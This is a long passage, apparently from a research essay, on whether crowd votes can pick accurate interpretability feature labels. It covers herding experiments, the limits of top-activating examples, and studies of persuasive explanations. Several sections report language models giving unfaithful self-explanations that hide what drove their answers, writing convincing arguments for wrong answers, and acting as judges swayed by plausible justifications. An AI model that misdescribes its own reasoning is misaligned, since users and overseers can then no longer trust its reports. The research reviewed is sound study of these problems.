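In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) explain why some experiments end in self-correction and others do not. They noticed that many people respond to which option is ahead and pay little attention to the size of its lead, so the chance that someone chooses an option jumps when it moves from slightly behind to slightly ahead. They call the size of this jump M. The other quantity in their theory is the gap in appeal, d, which is how much more often people choose the better-liked option when the two are tied.

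At a tie, people choose the less appealing option with probability (1 − d)/2. Once it is slightly ahead, half of the jump is added, and the probability becomes

½ + (M − d)/2.

If M is greater than d, this is more than one half. In that case, a less appealing option that gets slightly ahead by luck wins most of the following votes and may keep its lead forever.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on 57 questions from three experiments. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one trial for 27 of the 28 questions where M was greater than d, but for only 5 of the 29 where it wasn't. Some of these trials were short, so a few of the less appealing options that finished ahead might have lost their lead later.

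In one of the three experiments, Americans gave their opinion on 20 statements after learning whether Republicans or Democrats had supported each one more, but not by how much. For 19 of the 20 statements, the party naturally less inclined to agree became the main supporter at least once. People who see only who is ahead cannot notice that a lead is shrinking. A list of explanations sorted by votes, but without the counts, would have the same defect.

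Of the three studies, *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* is the closest match to voting on explanations, because its questions had right answers. Frey and van de Rijt asked groups of 10 to 14 people 30 questions with two options each. In one condition people answered independently, and in the other they answered in turn and could see the earlier answers. Seeing earlier answers made individuals more accurate on average but made majorities wrong more often. In one session, the majority was right on 24 of 25 questions when people answered independently and on 17 when they answered in turn. Independent majorities were also right more often in every other session except one, which was a tie.

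Both results can hold because copying makes the votes less independent. An unsure person often does well to copy the majority. But a copied vote adds no new information, so twelve votes may reflect the judgement of only four or five people, which leaves fewer independent votes to correct an early mistake.

Frey and van de Rijt then repeated the experiment online with 100 people per group. The European University Institute's summary, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), reports that later participants corrected early mistakes on easy questions. On difficult questions, when the first few people were wrong, the majority was still wrong after 100 answers.

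### What self-correction restores

A choice between songs has no correct answer, so "quality" in Music Lab could only mean popularity among people who chose independently. Van de Rijt, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues, both use the same definition, even for questions that do have a correct answer. Their crowds therefore return after a false start to the choice that most people would have made alone.

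If most people judging explanations alone would prefer a fluent but wrong label, self-correction would lead the crowd to that label. A faithful label that happened to get the first few votes would lose its lead, as the bad songs did. The evidence for self-correction therefore suggests that winners aren't arbitrary, but self-correction doesn't protect against a preference that most voters share.

The condition M > d also needs careful interpretation. Early votes are most likely to decide the winner when two labels have nearly equal appeal. If both labels mean the same thing, it hardly matters which one wins. Early votes probably do the most harm when the labels look interchangeable but lead to different predictions, as with "mentions of votes and voting" and "occurrences of the word 'vote'".

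### What herding does when few people vote

A world in Music Lab's ranked-list run collected about 1,000 downloads, or 21 per song, while explanations in Neuronpedia's game averaged well under one vote each. With so few votes, a lead has little chance to grow or be corrected.

For example, suppose a feature has two labels, and 60% of voters would choose the better one if they saw no votes, so d is 0.2. If M is 0.3, voters choose the better label 75% of the time when it is ahead, 60% when the two are tied, and 45% when it is behind. The table gives the chance that the better label is ahead after a given number of votes.

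| Votes | Votes hidden | Votes visible | Votes hidden, first vote wrong | Votes visible, first vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 36% | 27% |
| 9 | 73% | 72% | 59% | 45% |
| No limit | 100% | 85% | 100% | 69% |

With three votes, herding doesn't change the overall chance of a correct result, because following a correct first vote helps as much as following a wrong one hurts. With nine votes, it lowers that chance by about one percentage point. The earlier arithmetic, which treated herding as extra noise, overstates the harm to a label with only a few votes. Herding is harmful mainly in large crowds, where it stops additional votes from removing the remaining errors.

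The first vote matters a great deal on a small board, mainly because there are so few others. If it goes to the worse label, the better label wins only 36% of three-vote contests, even when voters can't see each other's votes. Where explanations have one vote or none, an accidental click can decide which one wins. At least two of Neuronpedia's early players reported voting by accident when they clicked on an explanation, and Lin added a warning before each player's first vote.

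M = 0.3 is a pessimistic assumption. In van de Rijt's experiment, the five questions with a clear jump had values between 0.07 and 0.23. With M below 0.2, the better label in this example would always win eventually, although that might take hundreds of votes.

### What Neuronpedia's players worried about

In 2023, one player wondered whether showing other people's answers right away caused confirmation bias. Another was already avoiding the listed explanations until forming an opinion, and suggested that the site hide them until the player clicked.

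Their concern was about players seeing the explanations, not the vote counts. GPT-4's explanation was usually on the list before any person had looked at the neuron. A player who has just read "words related to expressing personal emotions" may look for emotions in the passages and find some. None of the herding experiments tested this, because their participants learned what other people had chosen but weren't given an interpretation of the evidence. Seeing an explanation first would also affect the ones players wrote themselves, so it could narrow the list of candidates before voting began.

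Lin agreed that there was some risk and was interested in hiding explanations by default. He had shown them to avoid duplicates. Players who couldn't see the list would often submit near-copies of existing explanations, which would clutter the list and split the vote. If two people vote for "banana", two for "bananas" and three for "cherry", then "cherry" wins, although four of the seven voters thought the neuron was about bananas.

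Visible votes may even help here. A voter who sees that "bananas" has two votes and "banana" has none can also vote for "bananas", which keeps the wrong label from winning. Hiding all votes would prevent this coordination as well as the herding.

Lin didn't think duplicates were a decisive objection. The site could check each new explanation against the existing ones, perhaps by asking GPT-4, and count a close match as a vote for the one already listed. But he saw a danger in making the check too loose, because two explanations can look almost the same and get very different scores. If the site merged them, it would lose the better explanation and credit its author's vote to the worse one.

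## What voters can and cannot judge from a feature's strongest examples

A careful voter who ignores the other votes and the existing labels avoids herding, but still sees only the feature's top-activating examples, a few passages chosen because the feature is strongest there. These passages are usually enough to reject a label about the wrong subject. They are much less useful for deciding how broad the label should be, so even careful, independent voters can agree on one that covers too much or too little.

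### Patterns that change with the text

The best-known warning about top-activating examples comes from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021). In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they studied an older Google language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the list as a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values.

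On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to people asking what a song means. Its strongest examples from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. Its strongest examples from novels described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A voter who had seen only the Quora questions would have had good reason to vote for the explanation "questions about the meaning of songs".

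To find out how common such patterns were, the researchers gave annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the strongest examples for a neuron, and others contained the strongest examples for a random direction, which mixes all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions. The rest contained sentences drawn at random from one of the text collections. Two annotators looked at each set. They knew which collection it came from but not whether its sentences were strong examples or random ones.

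| Ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in the random sentences, so they were not just imagining patterns everywhere. The samples are small, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 80% and 14%. Surprisingly, random directions did as well as neurons. A clear pattern in the top ten is therefore almost no evidence that someone has picked a meaningful unit of this model. The patterns were also unstable, since each neuron had an average of 2.5 different ones across four text collections.

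Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mostly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. The text collections also occupy different regions, so the topic at the edge often differs from one collection to another. In the same way, the ten northernmost buildings might all be warehouses in one town and student housing in another, but neither fact explains what "north" means. A few odd sentences don't explain the effect, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 1% of the Quora questions, which had made up 48% of the top examples, and when they removed the most unusual 10%.

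The annotators were another source of error. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets. On a small voting board, the result could depend on which of these two annotators voted.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency in all four collections rose or fell steadily as the neuron's value increased. Chance would almost never produce this. Even then, the top ten sentences may share something more obvious, which people will notice instead.

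### How much sparse autoencoders help

The problem should be smaller for SAE features. A BERT neuron has some value for every sentence, so ten sentences show only a tiny part of its activity. The Llama "vote" feature, by contrast, is active on only about 40 tokens in a million. If a site searched a million tokens and showed ten examples, a voter would see about a quarter of the tokens on which the feature was active. If the site searched a hundred million tokens, ten examples would cover only about one in 400.

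Early results were consistent with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improving labels without making them accurate across a feature's full range of activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tested labels on randomly chosen passages instead of the usual mixture of strongly activating and random ones. Scores fell substantially, so the labels described the strongest activity better than the rest. SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers, and their scores were probably too low because random passages seldom activate such sparse features.

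The same work found that single positions in the model's main internal representation were no easier to interpret than random directions. This makes the BERT result less alarming, because the neurons that the annotators judged may have been poor units of analysis, which would explain why random directions did equally well.

The choice of text still matters for SAEs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that more features of a large SAE became active when the researchers used text closer to the training data. About 15% of the SAE's 131,000 features were still active fewer than 200 times. A smaller SAE, with 16,000 features, seemed to depend less on the choice of text. These figures measure how often features are active and don't show that their labels would change. But if a site's collection lacks the text that activates a feature most strongly,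 voters will judge the feature by weaker examples.

Some SAE features also have an obvious pattern that is wrong or incomplete. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested features on newly generated passages that should activate them. Eight features had automated scores above 0.9 but did not respond to any of their new passages. The test may be at fault for three of them, because their passages began with the text meant to activate the feature and so gave it no earlier context. The other five probably need something beyond the visible pattern, but five cases are too few to show how often this happens.

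Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on models with random weights often get automated scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. This is roughly comparable to the result for random directions in BERT. It is less clear whether people would be equally impressed by such features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) note that direct human comparisons of neurons with SAE-style features are still limited.

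### Why a perfect fit can be wrong

A feature's top-activating examples can leave out some of what it responds to. Suppose a collection has 10,000 passages, and 100 of them are about voting of some kind. A feature is active on exactly those 100, and most strongly on the ones about elections, so its top ten examples are all about elections. Voters choose among four labels for this feature.

| Label | Passages the label covers | Fits the top ten | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
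|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting (correct) | 100 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| group decisions (too broad) | 400, including all 100 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| elections (too narrow) | 40 of the 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.63 |
| cooking (unrelated) | 200, none of the 100 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |

The voter can reject "cooking" at once, but the other three labels fit all ten top examples. Those examples don't include the passages the voter would need to choose between the three. The voter would need a passage where the feature is inactive, such as one about a family choosing a holiday, to see that "group decisions" is too broad, and one where it is weakly active, such as one about viewers voting in a talent show, to see that "elections" is too narrow.

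Checking a label against the ten strongest passages measures its recall only on those passages, so "elections" gets a perfect score even though its recall over all 100 active passages is 0.4.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well different scores detect labels that are too narrow or too broad. They imitated a narrow label by randomly removing half of the inputs that a correct label covers, and a broad one by adding enough random inputs to the original set to double its size. A useful score should fall in both cases. On average across neurons from several vision and language models, recall fell for 99% of neurons when the label became too narrow, but for none when it became too broad. Correlation, calculated over all inputs, fell for more than 99% in both cases.

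Adding a few random passages doesn't work well because counterexamples are rare. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated the correlation from 25 top and 25 random inputs, it detected labels that were too broad for only 60% of neurons. In the voting example, 300 of the 10,000 passages would expose "group decisions", so five random passages would include one only 14% of the time. A 95% chance would take about 100 random passages. For "elections", which only 60 passages would expose, it would take about 500. Most SAE features are active much less often than the one in this example, which makes useful passages even harder to find by chance.

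Voters can judge a label much better if they test it on sentences they choose, rather than relying on the top examples. Someone who suspects that "group decisions" is too broad can type one sentence about a family choosing a holiday into Neuronpedia's test box and see whether the feature activates. Voters can also compare rival labels to find useful tests. For example, a sentence about a talent show could help them choose between "voting" and "elections", since only "voting" covers it. But a site can't assume that most voters will run such tests.

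The top examples alone still help in judging a label. Oikarinen and colleagues also studied neurons whose meaning they already knew, such as those in a model's final layer that each represent one category. They checked whether each kind of score ranked correct pairings of neuron and label above incorrect ones. On a scale where guessing gets about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1, recall got 0.67 and correlation got 0.88. Most of the incorrect pairings gave a neuron a label that belonged to something else, so this mainly tested whether the scores could reject unrelated labels such as "cooking". The result supports the view that votes work as a filter, though these were calculated scores rather than people's choices.

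### Labels that fit many features

A label can have the right breadth and still fail to identify the feature. McCann reanalysed 722 features that had only 235 different labels. Of these features, 82.1% shared a label with at least one other, and about 40% shared theirs with nine or more. The features came from SAEs for two language models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M, and experts had labelled them for a project called Sparse Feature Circuits. The percentages may be slightly off, because the reported totals for the two models add up to 747 rather than 722, and McCann mentions only one duplicate.

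Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5, bits. McCann calculates that the average label supplies 6.65 bits. The missing 2.85 bits leave a reader who knows only the label with about seven candidate features.

The experts often noticed differences that their labels omitted. Their notes on the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing, computer code and the use of several languages. Some notes add that the feature predicts particular words, such as "are" or "were". The notes about predicted words matter most for causal accuracy, because they describe the feature's effect on the output, while "plural nouns" describes only the text that activates it. The labels averaged three words, which left little room for either kind of detail. Voters can't choose a more detailed label unless somebody adds one to the list.

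McCann argues that an explanation should help a reader tell a feature from its neighbours, and proposes a discrimination score to measure this. Let f be the feature and g another feature that is active on many of the same texts. The scorer collects texts t⁺ that activate f but not g, and texts t⁻ that activate g but not f. A judge who knows only the label of f estimates how likely f is to be active on each text. The score for this neighbour is

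P(judge's estimate for t⁺ > judge's estimate for t⁻),

and the final score is the average over several neighbours. A label that separates f from g perfectly scores 1, and one that fits both equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the method costs roughly 32 times as much as ordinary detection scoring. McCann has proposed it but not yet tested it on real labels.

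In an ordinary vote, people compare several labels for one feature and have no particular reason to look at other features with the same label. If "plural nouns" and "plural nouns in algebra" both fit the passages, a voter can't tell from the page whether the shorter label also fits a hundred other features.

However, several features may really have the same role, as McCann partly accepts, and inventing differences between them would then make the labels worse. The count of 101 features labelled "plural nouns" also overstates the confusion in practice, because those features are spread over 18 locations in the two models, an average of fewer than six per location, and each feature's page gives its location.

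This reply is right about some shared labels, but nobody knows how many. Comparing the texts that activate two features can show whether the features respond to the same things. A researcher would have to alter each feature and compare the effects to find out whether they also have the same function in the model.

### What people can judge well

The best evidence for human judges comes from a crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues. Paid workers saw a neuron's label and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the concept. The researchers then compared these selections with the neuron's activity. Because the workers never rated the label itself, it gained nothing from sounding clever or detailed.

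The comparison used the ordinary correlation coefficient. For n images, let aᵢ be the neuron's activity on image i, and let cᵢ be the estimated probability that the image contains the concept. With means ā and c̄ and standard deviations σₐ and σ_c, the score is

ρ = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐσ_c).

The score is 1 when the neuron's activity rises and falls exactly with the concept, and about 0 when the two are unrelated. Images that don't activate the neuron also count, so a label that is too broad scores lower, as "group decisions" did in the voting example.

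Calculating this score directly is expensive. For one neuron and one label, workers would have to check 50,000 images at a cost of about $600. Most of the money would be wasted, because most concepts are absent from nearly all of the images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore drew informative images more often. The ideal method would choose each image with a probability proportional to

|(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄)|,

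which is the size of its contribution to the correlation. The workers' answers aren't available in advance, so the researchers used SigLIP, an inexpensive model that matches images with text, to estimate them. They also gave every image some chance of selection in case SigLIP was wrong. To avoid biasing the result, they gave less weight to images that they were more likely to draw. An image with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

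The published version of the study estimates the workers' error rate at about 23%, compared with 13% in the early version. This weakens the case for simply counting votes. At the 23% rate, if errors are independent, a majority of three workers is wrong 13% of the time, and a majority of nine is wrong 3.5% of the time.

Rare concepts make majority voting even less reliable, and Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to correct for this. If η is the error rate, the odds that the concept is present are

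prior odds × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes answers − no answers).

Suppose the concept appears in 5% of images, and two of three workers say it is present in a given image. A majority vote would accept their answer, but with an error rate of 23%, the probability that the concept is there is only 15%. If all three say yes, it rises to 66%. False alarms are common because so many images lack the concept. The researchers also tried using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior probability, which gave the most accurate results.

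Choosing images better and combining ratings in this way together made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. The researchers could score 1,000 neuron-label pairs for $2,160, using 180 images per pair and three workers per image, instead of about $90,000. They had first tested the method on ten neurons with known image labels, where the two techniques together worked far better than either alone.

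More careful judges would also help. When three of the researchers rated images, their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.40 for the paid workers. Some of the workers' errors therefore came from carelessness or misunderstanding rather than the difficulty of the task. A board of specialists might need far fewer votes than one open to everybody.

The results also show that the strongest examples can mislead the people or models writing the labels. Linear Explanations, the method that scored best, was the only one designed to describe a neuron's whole range of activity. Two newer methods that use language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focused on the images that activated each neuron most strongly and produced labels that were too specific. Even the best method's average correlation was only about 0.2. Poor labels are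 one possible reason, but some neurons respond to such a mixture of things that no short label could do much better.

People may also recognise patterns that an automated scorer misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* examined eight features chosen at random from those that responded reliably to new passages but had automated scores of 0.6 or less. Most looked interpretable to the researchers. The sample is small and was judged by eye, but it supports the complaint from Neuronpedia's founder that the scorer sometimes missed context obvious to a person.

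It is unclear how far the crowdsourcing results apply to Neuronpedia. Most people can recognise a goat in a photograph, but many voters may lack the knowledge to decide whether a passage contains a "legal clause". The workers also judged images the researchers had selected, while a voter on a feature page mostly sees the strongest examples. The study suggests that people can make useful judgements if a site gives them suitable inputs and a narrow question, but it isn't evidence that they will choose the right label from the top ten passages.

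The study measured only activation accuracy. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well.

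## Whether fluent explanations persuade when they are wrong

When several labels fit a feature's strongest examples equally well, voters may choose the one that reads best. That is a problem unless the best-written label is usually the most accurate. Psychologists and AI researchers have tested this kind of judgement by varying an explanation's wording independently of its accuracy. Wording swayed people in most of these experiments, though often less than the papers' titles suggest. Few of the explanations resembled a feature label.

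### What an explanation can be wrong about

Suppose a language model predicts that a dropped glass will break. "Glass is brittle" is a claim about the world, and it is true whatever happened inside the model. "I predicted this because the floor was tiled" is a self-explanation, a model's account of its own answer. It is false if the model would have made the same prediction for a carpeted floor, even though tiled floors do break glasses. Labeling one of the model's features "fragile objects" makes a claim about when that feature is active or how it affects the output.

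Most of the persuasion experiments used explanations of the world, which people can check against what they already know. Other researchers cite some of these experiments as evidence about self-explanations, in which a model describes its own reasoning. But people have no such knowledge of a model's reasoning, and a self-explanation usually comes with nothing else to check it against. A feature label at least comes with passages that may contradict it.

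### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg and others published the best-known experiments in 2008. Participants read about psychological findings and rated how satisfying they found an explanation of each. One finding was the "curse of knowledge," in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation.

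*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original study, which tested 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts, and it made good explanations less satisfying to experts.

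Researchers disagreed for years about how much this finding mattered. In Discover's *Critiquing a Classic*, an admirer of the study argued that nobody could say whether the effect was large or small. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that most attempts to replicate the effect, and a related effect of brain images, had failed. In their own experiments, people found a neuroscience study persuasive when its outcome matched their beliefs and criticised the identical study when it didn't.

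The effect of the images has not held up. In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) tested 385 college students and found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more appealing. But pictures of the brain added nothing, as *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* points out. The effect of the words has more support. Väth and colleagues cite Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople.

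Väth and colleagues also ran two studies of their own. In the first, 887 students at the University of Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one averaged −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. Adding neuroscience mainly lowered the good explanation's rating and barely raised the bad one's, so the gap between them shrank from 0.87 to 0.21. The study used only one item, and the ratings varied a lot from year to year.

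In the second, 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience, rated explanations of 18 findings online. At every level of expertise they preferred good explanations to bad ones, though by surprisingly little. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among the less expert, and it did not raise the ratings of bad explanations significantly more than those of good ones.

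Voters choose between explanations rather than rate them, and Weisberg and others tested choices as well as ratings. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people who compared a good and a bad explanation usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had this effect, even without jargon.

People have other preferences that may not track accuracy. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists preferences for explanations that are longer, that include more causes, or that merely name the phenomenon, such as saying that a person sleeps badly because of insomnia. However, Väth and colleagues cite several studies that ruled out length as the cause of the neuroscience effect.

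### Arguments for wrong answers

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested arguments written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took 100 everyday questions from two test sets, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, and picked a right and a wrong answer to each. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. Five people then rated each answer in each condition, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

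| Average rating | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions, no argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| Social questions, argument in favour | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| General questions, no argument | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| General questions, argument in favour | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |

Arguments for the answers made wrong ones seem more plausible and, surprisingly, right ones less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt the obvious when someone argues for it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of this shift towards the middle of the scale could be noise. But arguments against wrong answers lowered their already low ratings by almost half a point, away from the middle, so the arguments must have had some effect.

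Right answers still generally scored well above wrong ones. On the social questions, a wrong answer with an argument for it scored 2.81, while a right answer with no argument scored 4.10. The wrong answer scored higher only on the social questions, and only when it had an argument for it and the right answer had an argument against it (2.81 to 2.72).

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in *When AI Persuades* that people trusted an AI's wrong answers almost as much as its right ones when they relied on the accompanying explanations. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and a short explanation by Meta's Llama 3.3 that justified the answer even when it was wrong, as 30 were. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on. In about 65% of cases they relied on the explanation, and their trust in those cases averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59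 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76.

People who relied on the explanations therefore couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. The study does not show that explanations increased their trust in wrong answers, because nobody saw an answer without an explanation. Fan and colleagues had also discarded the explanations that a language model rated least trustworthy. Participants who spotted an error may have credited their own knowledge instead of the explanation. In that case, the errors left in the group that credited the explanation would be mostly undetected ones.

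The most persuasive explanations looked like expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and emotional language generally did worse. The researchers compared 126 combinations of style and content, so luck probably influenced the exact order at the top. People trusted wrong answers about a point less on easy questions than on hard ones.

### When explanations help people catch errors

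Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included a group that saw no explanations. They gave 125 high school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
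|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people judged more accurately with any of the explanations than with none. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points, and it raised acceptance of right answers by about 14. Each group had only 25 people, so a four-point difference could easily be chance. The paper's conclusion that one-sided arguments and reasoning text persuade people without informing them is stronger than these results support.

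Showing arguments for and against an answer did best at exposing wrong answers to the exam problems, but in Palta and colleagues' experiment it narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference. Most people already know where one can listen to a radio in private, so arguments on both sides mainly confuse them, but they can't solve the exam problems and need some way to find a flaw. Judging a feature label is probably more like judging an answer to an exam problem.

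Other studies also have mixed results. Palod and colleagues report that in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of 136 people, those who saw no explanation did better than those who saw ChatGPT's explanations or some common kinds of highlighting. The quality of the explanation surely matters too. The full title of *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) makes an exception for when the models are "Convincingly Wrong".

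### A model's account of its own answer

Palta's and Fan's experiments show that models can argue convincingly for wrong answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the experiments as evidence that people find self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong. But in both experiments the researchers told a model which answer to defend, so the results don't show whether people notice when a model misdescribes how it reached an answer.

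*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example of how hard it can be to notice that a fluent explanation is wrong. A model had to decide whether "David Silva took a throw in" was a plausible sentence. It answered yes, because throw-ins are common in football. After researchers swapped the order of the two options, it answered no, because midfielders don't usually take throw-ins. Either reason sounds fine alone, but neither mentions the order of the options, which had changed the answer.

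Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and others that tested self-explanations more directly. Users who saw a single response trusted it equally whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful. This result leaves open whether users could better distinguish the two kinds if they saw two explanations side by side, as in a vote.

Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek R1 produced while solving the problem, and for 83% of the one-sided arguments that a different model wrote afterwards. Reasoning text is not always faithful, but the one-sided arguments had no connection to the process that participants thought they were learning about.

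Plausibility and faithfulness can also rise together. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models explain a decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. Larger models' edits changed the decision more often and agreed better with the evidence that people considered important. But a prompt that guided models with rationales made the edits more human-like and less faithful. Rival labels on Neuronpedia can differ in both model and prompt, so the most plausible label could come from a better model or just from a prompt that favours polished prose.

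Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, found a gap between how people rated explanations and how useful the explanations were to another model. They compared explanations from two versions of GPT-2. On the harder of two question sets, three of the researchers found valid reasoning in 28.5% of one version's explanations and 10.7% of the other's. The team then gave the explanations to another model that had to choose among five answers. It was right 46.0% of the time with the better-rated explanations and 46.8% with the others. People might have benefited more from the better-rated explanations, but the study didn't test this.

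Training a model to give more plausible explanations doesn't reliably make them more faithful either. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers whose explanations highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. Training methods that rewarded highlighting the object itself raised the average share of highlighting on the object by up to 14 percentage points, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points when misleading cues no longer helped.

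### Language models as voters

Language models can judge feature labels far more cheaply than people can, but they may be easier to sway. Palta and colleagues repeated their experiment with 17 language models and found that arguments for wrong answers raised the models' ratings of those answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points, about twice the increase for people. Unlike people, the models also rated right answers higher after reading an argument for them.

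In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can process images as judges that could see the evidence. Each model received a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer. The main set contained 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. Without explanations, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average, but with a plain justification they rejected only 29.7%. Arguments that used deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect, and more rhetorical ones were no more effective.

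The models also became more willing to accept right answers, wrongly rejecting 12.6% of them instead of 23.3%. To separate leniency from the ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, R the share of right answers that it rejects, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

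d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½[z(W) + z(R)].

A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means the judge is more lenient. When both are calculated from the average rates, plain justifications lower c from −0.46 to −0.84 but hardly change d′, which goes from 0.54 to 0.61. The judges became more lenient without clearly getting better or worse at telling the answers apart.

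Leniency alone would not distort a vote, because raising every candidate equally leaves their order unchanged. The damage comes when a wrong candidate gets more help than a right one. The same theory gives a rough idea of how much damage to expect. Suppose a judge compares a right and a wrong answer and picks the one that seems more likely to be right. The average rates then imply these chances of a correct choice:

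| Which answer has a justification | Chance of picking the right answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 65% |
| Both | 67% |
| Only the right one | 75% |
| Only the wrong one | 56% |

Cai and colleagues did not run this comparison, so the table is only an illustration. The comparison resembles the neuroscience choice task, in which people chose wrongly mainly when only the bad explanation had the attractive addition.

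Generic explanations with no specific content made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much stricter. The effect of plausible explanations varied by judge. The eight open models rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers when these came with plausible explanations. Four of the six proprietary models rejected 4 to 13 points fewer, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more.

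Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from being persuaded. On a separate set of easy questions, which the judges could answer correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question first, helped on average but not with every model.

Model voters may also judge explanations differently from human voters. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that convincing explanations of wrong answers affected both models and people, but that the models' ratings of fluency, correctness and convincingness did not correlate significantly with people's ratings. However, the human raters agreed poorly with each other, which would weaken any correlation.

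### What carries over to feature labels

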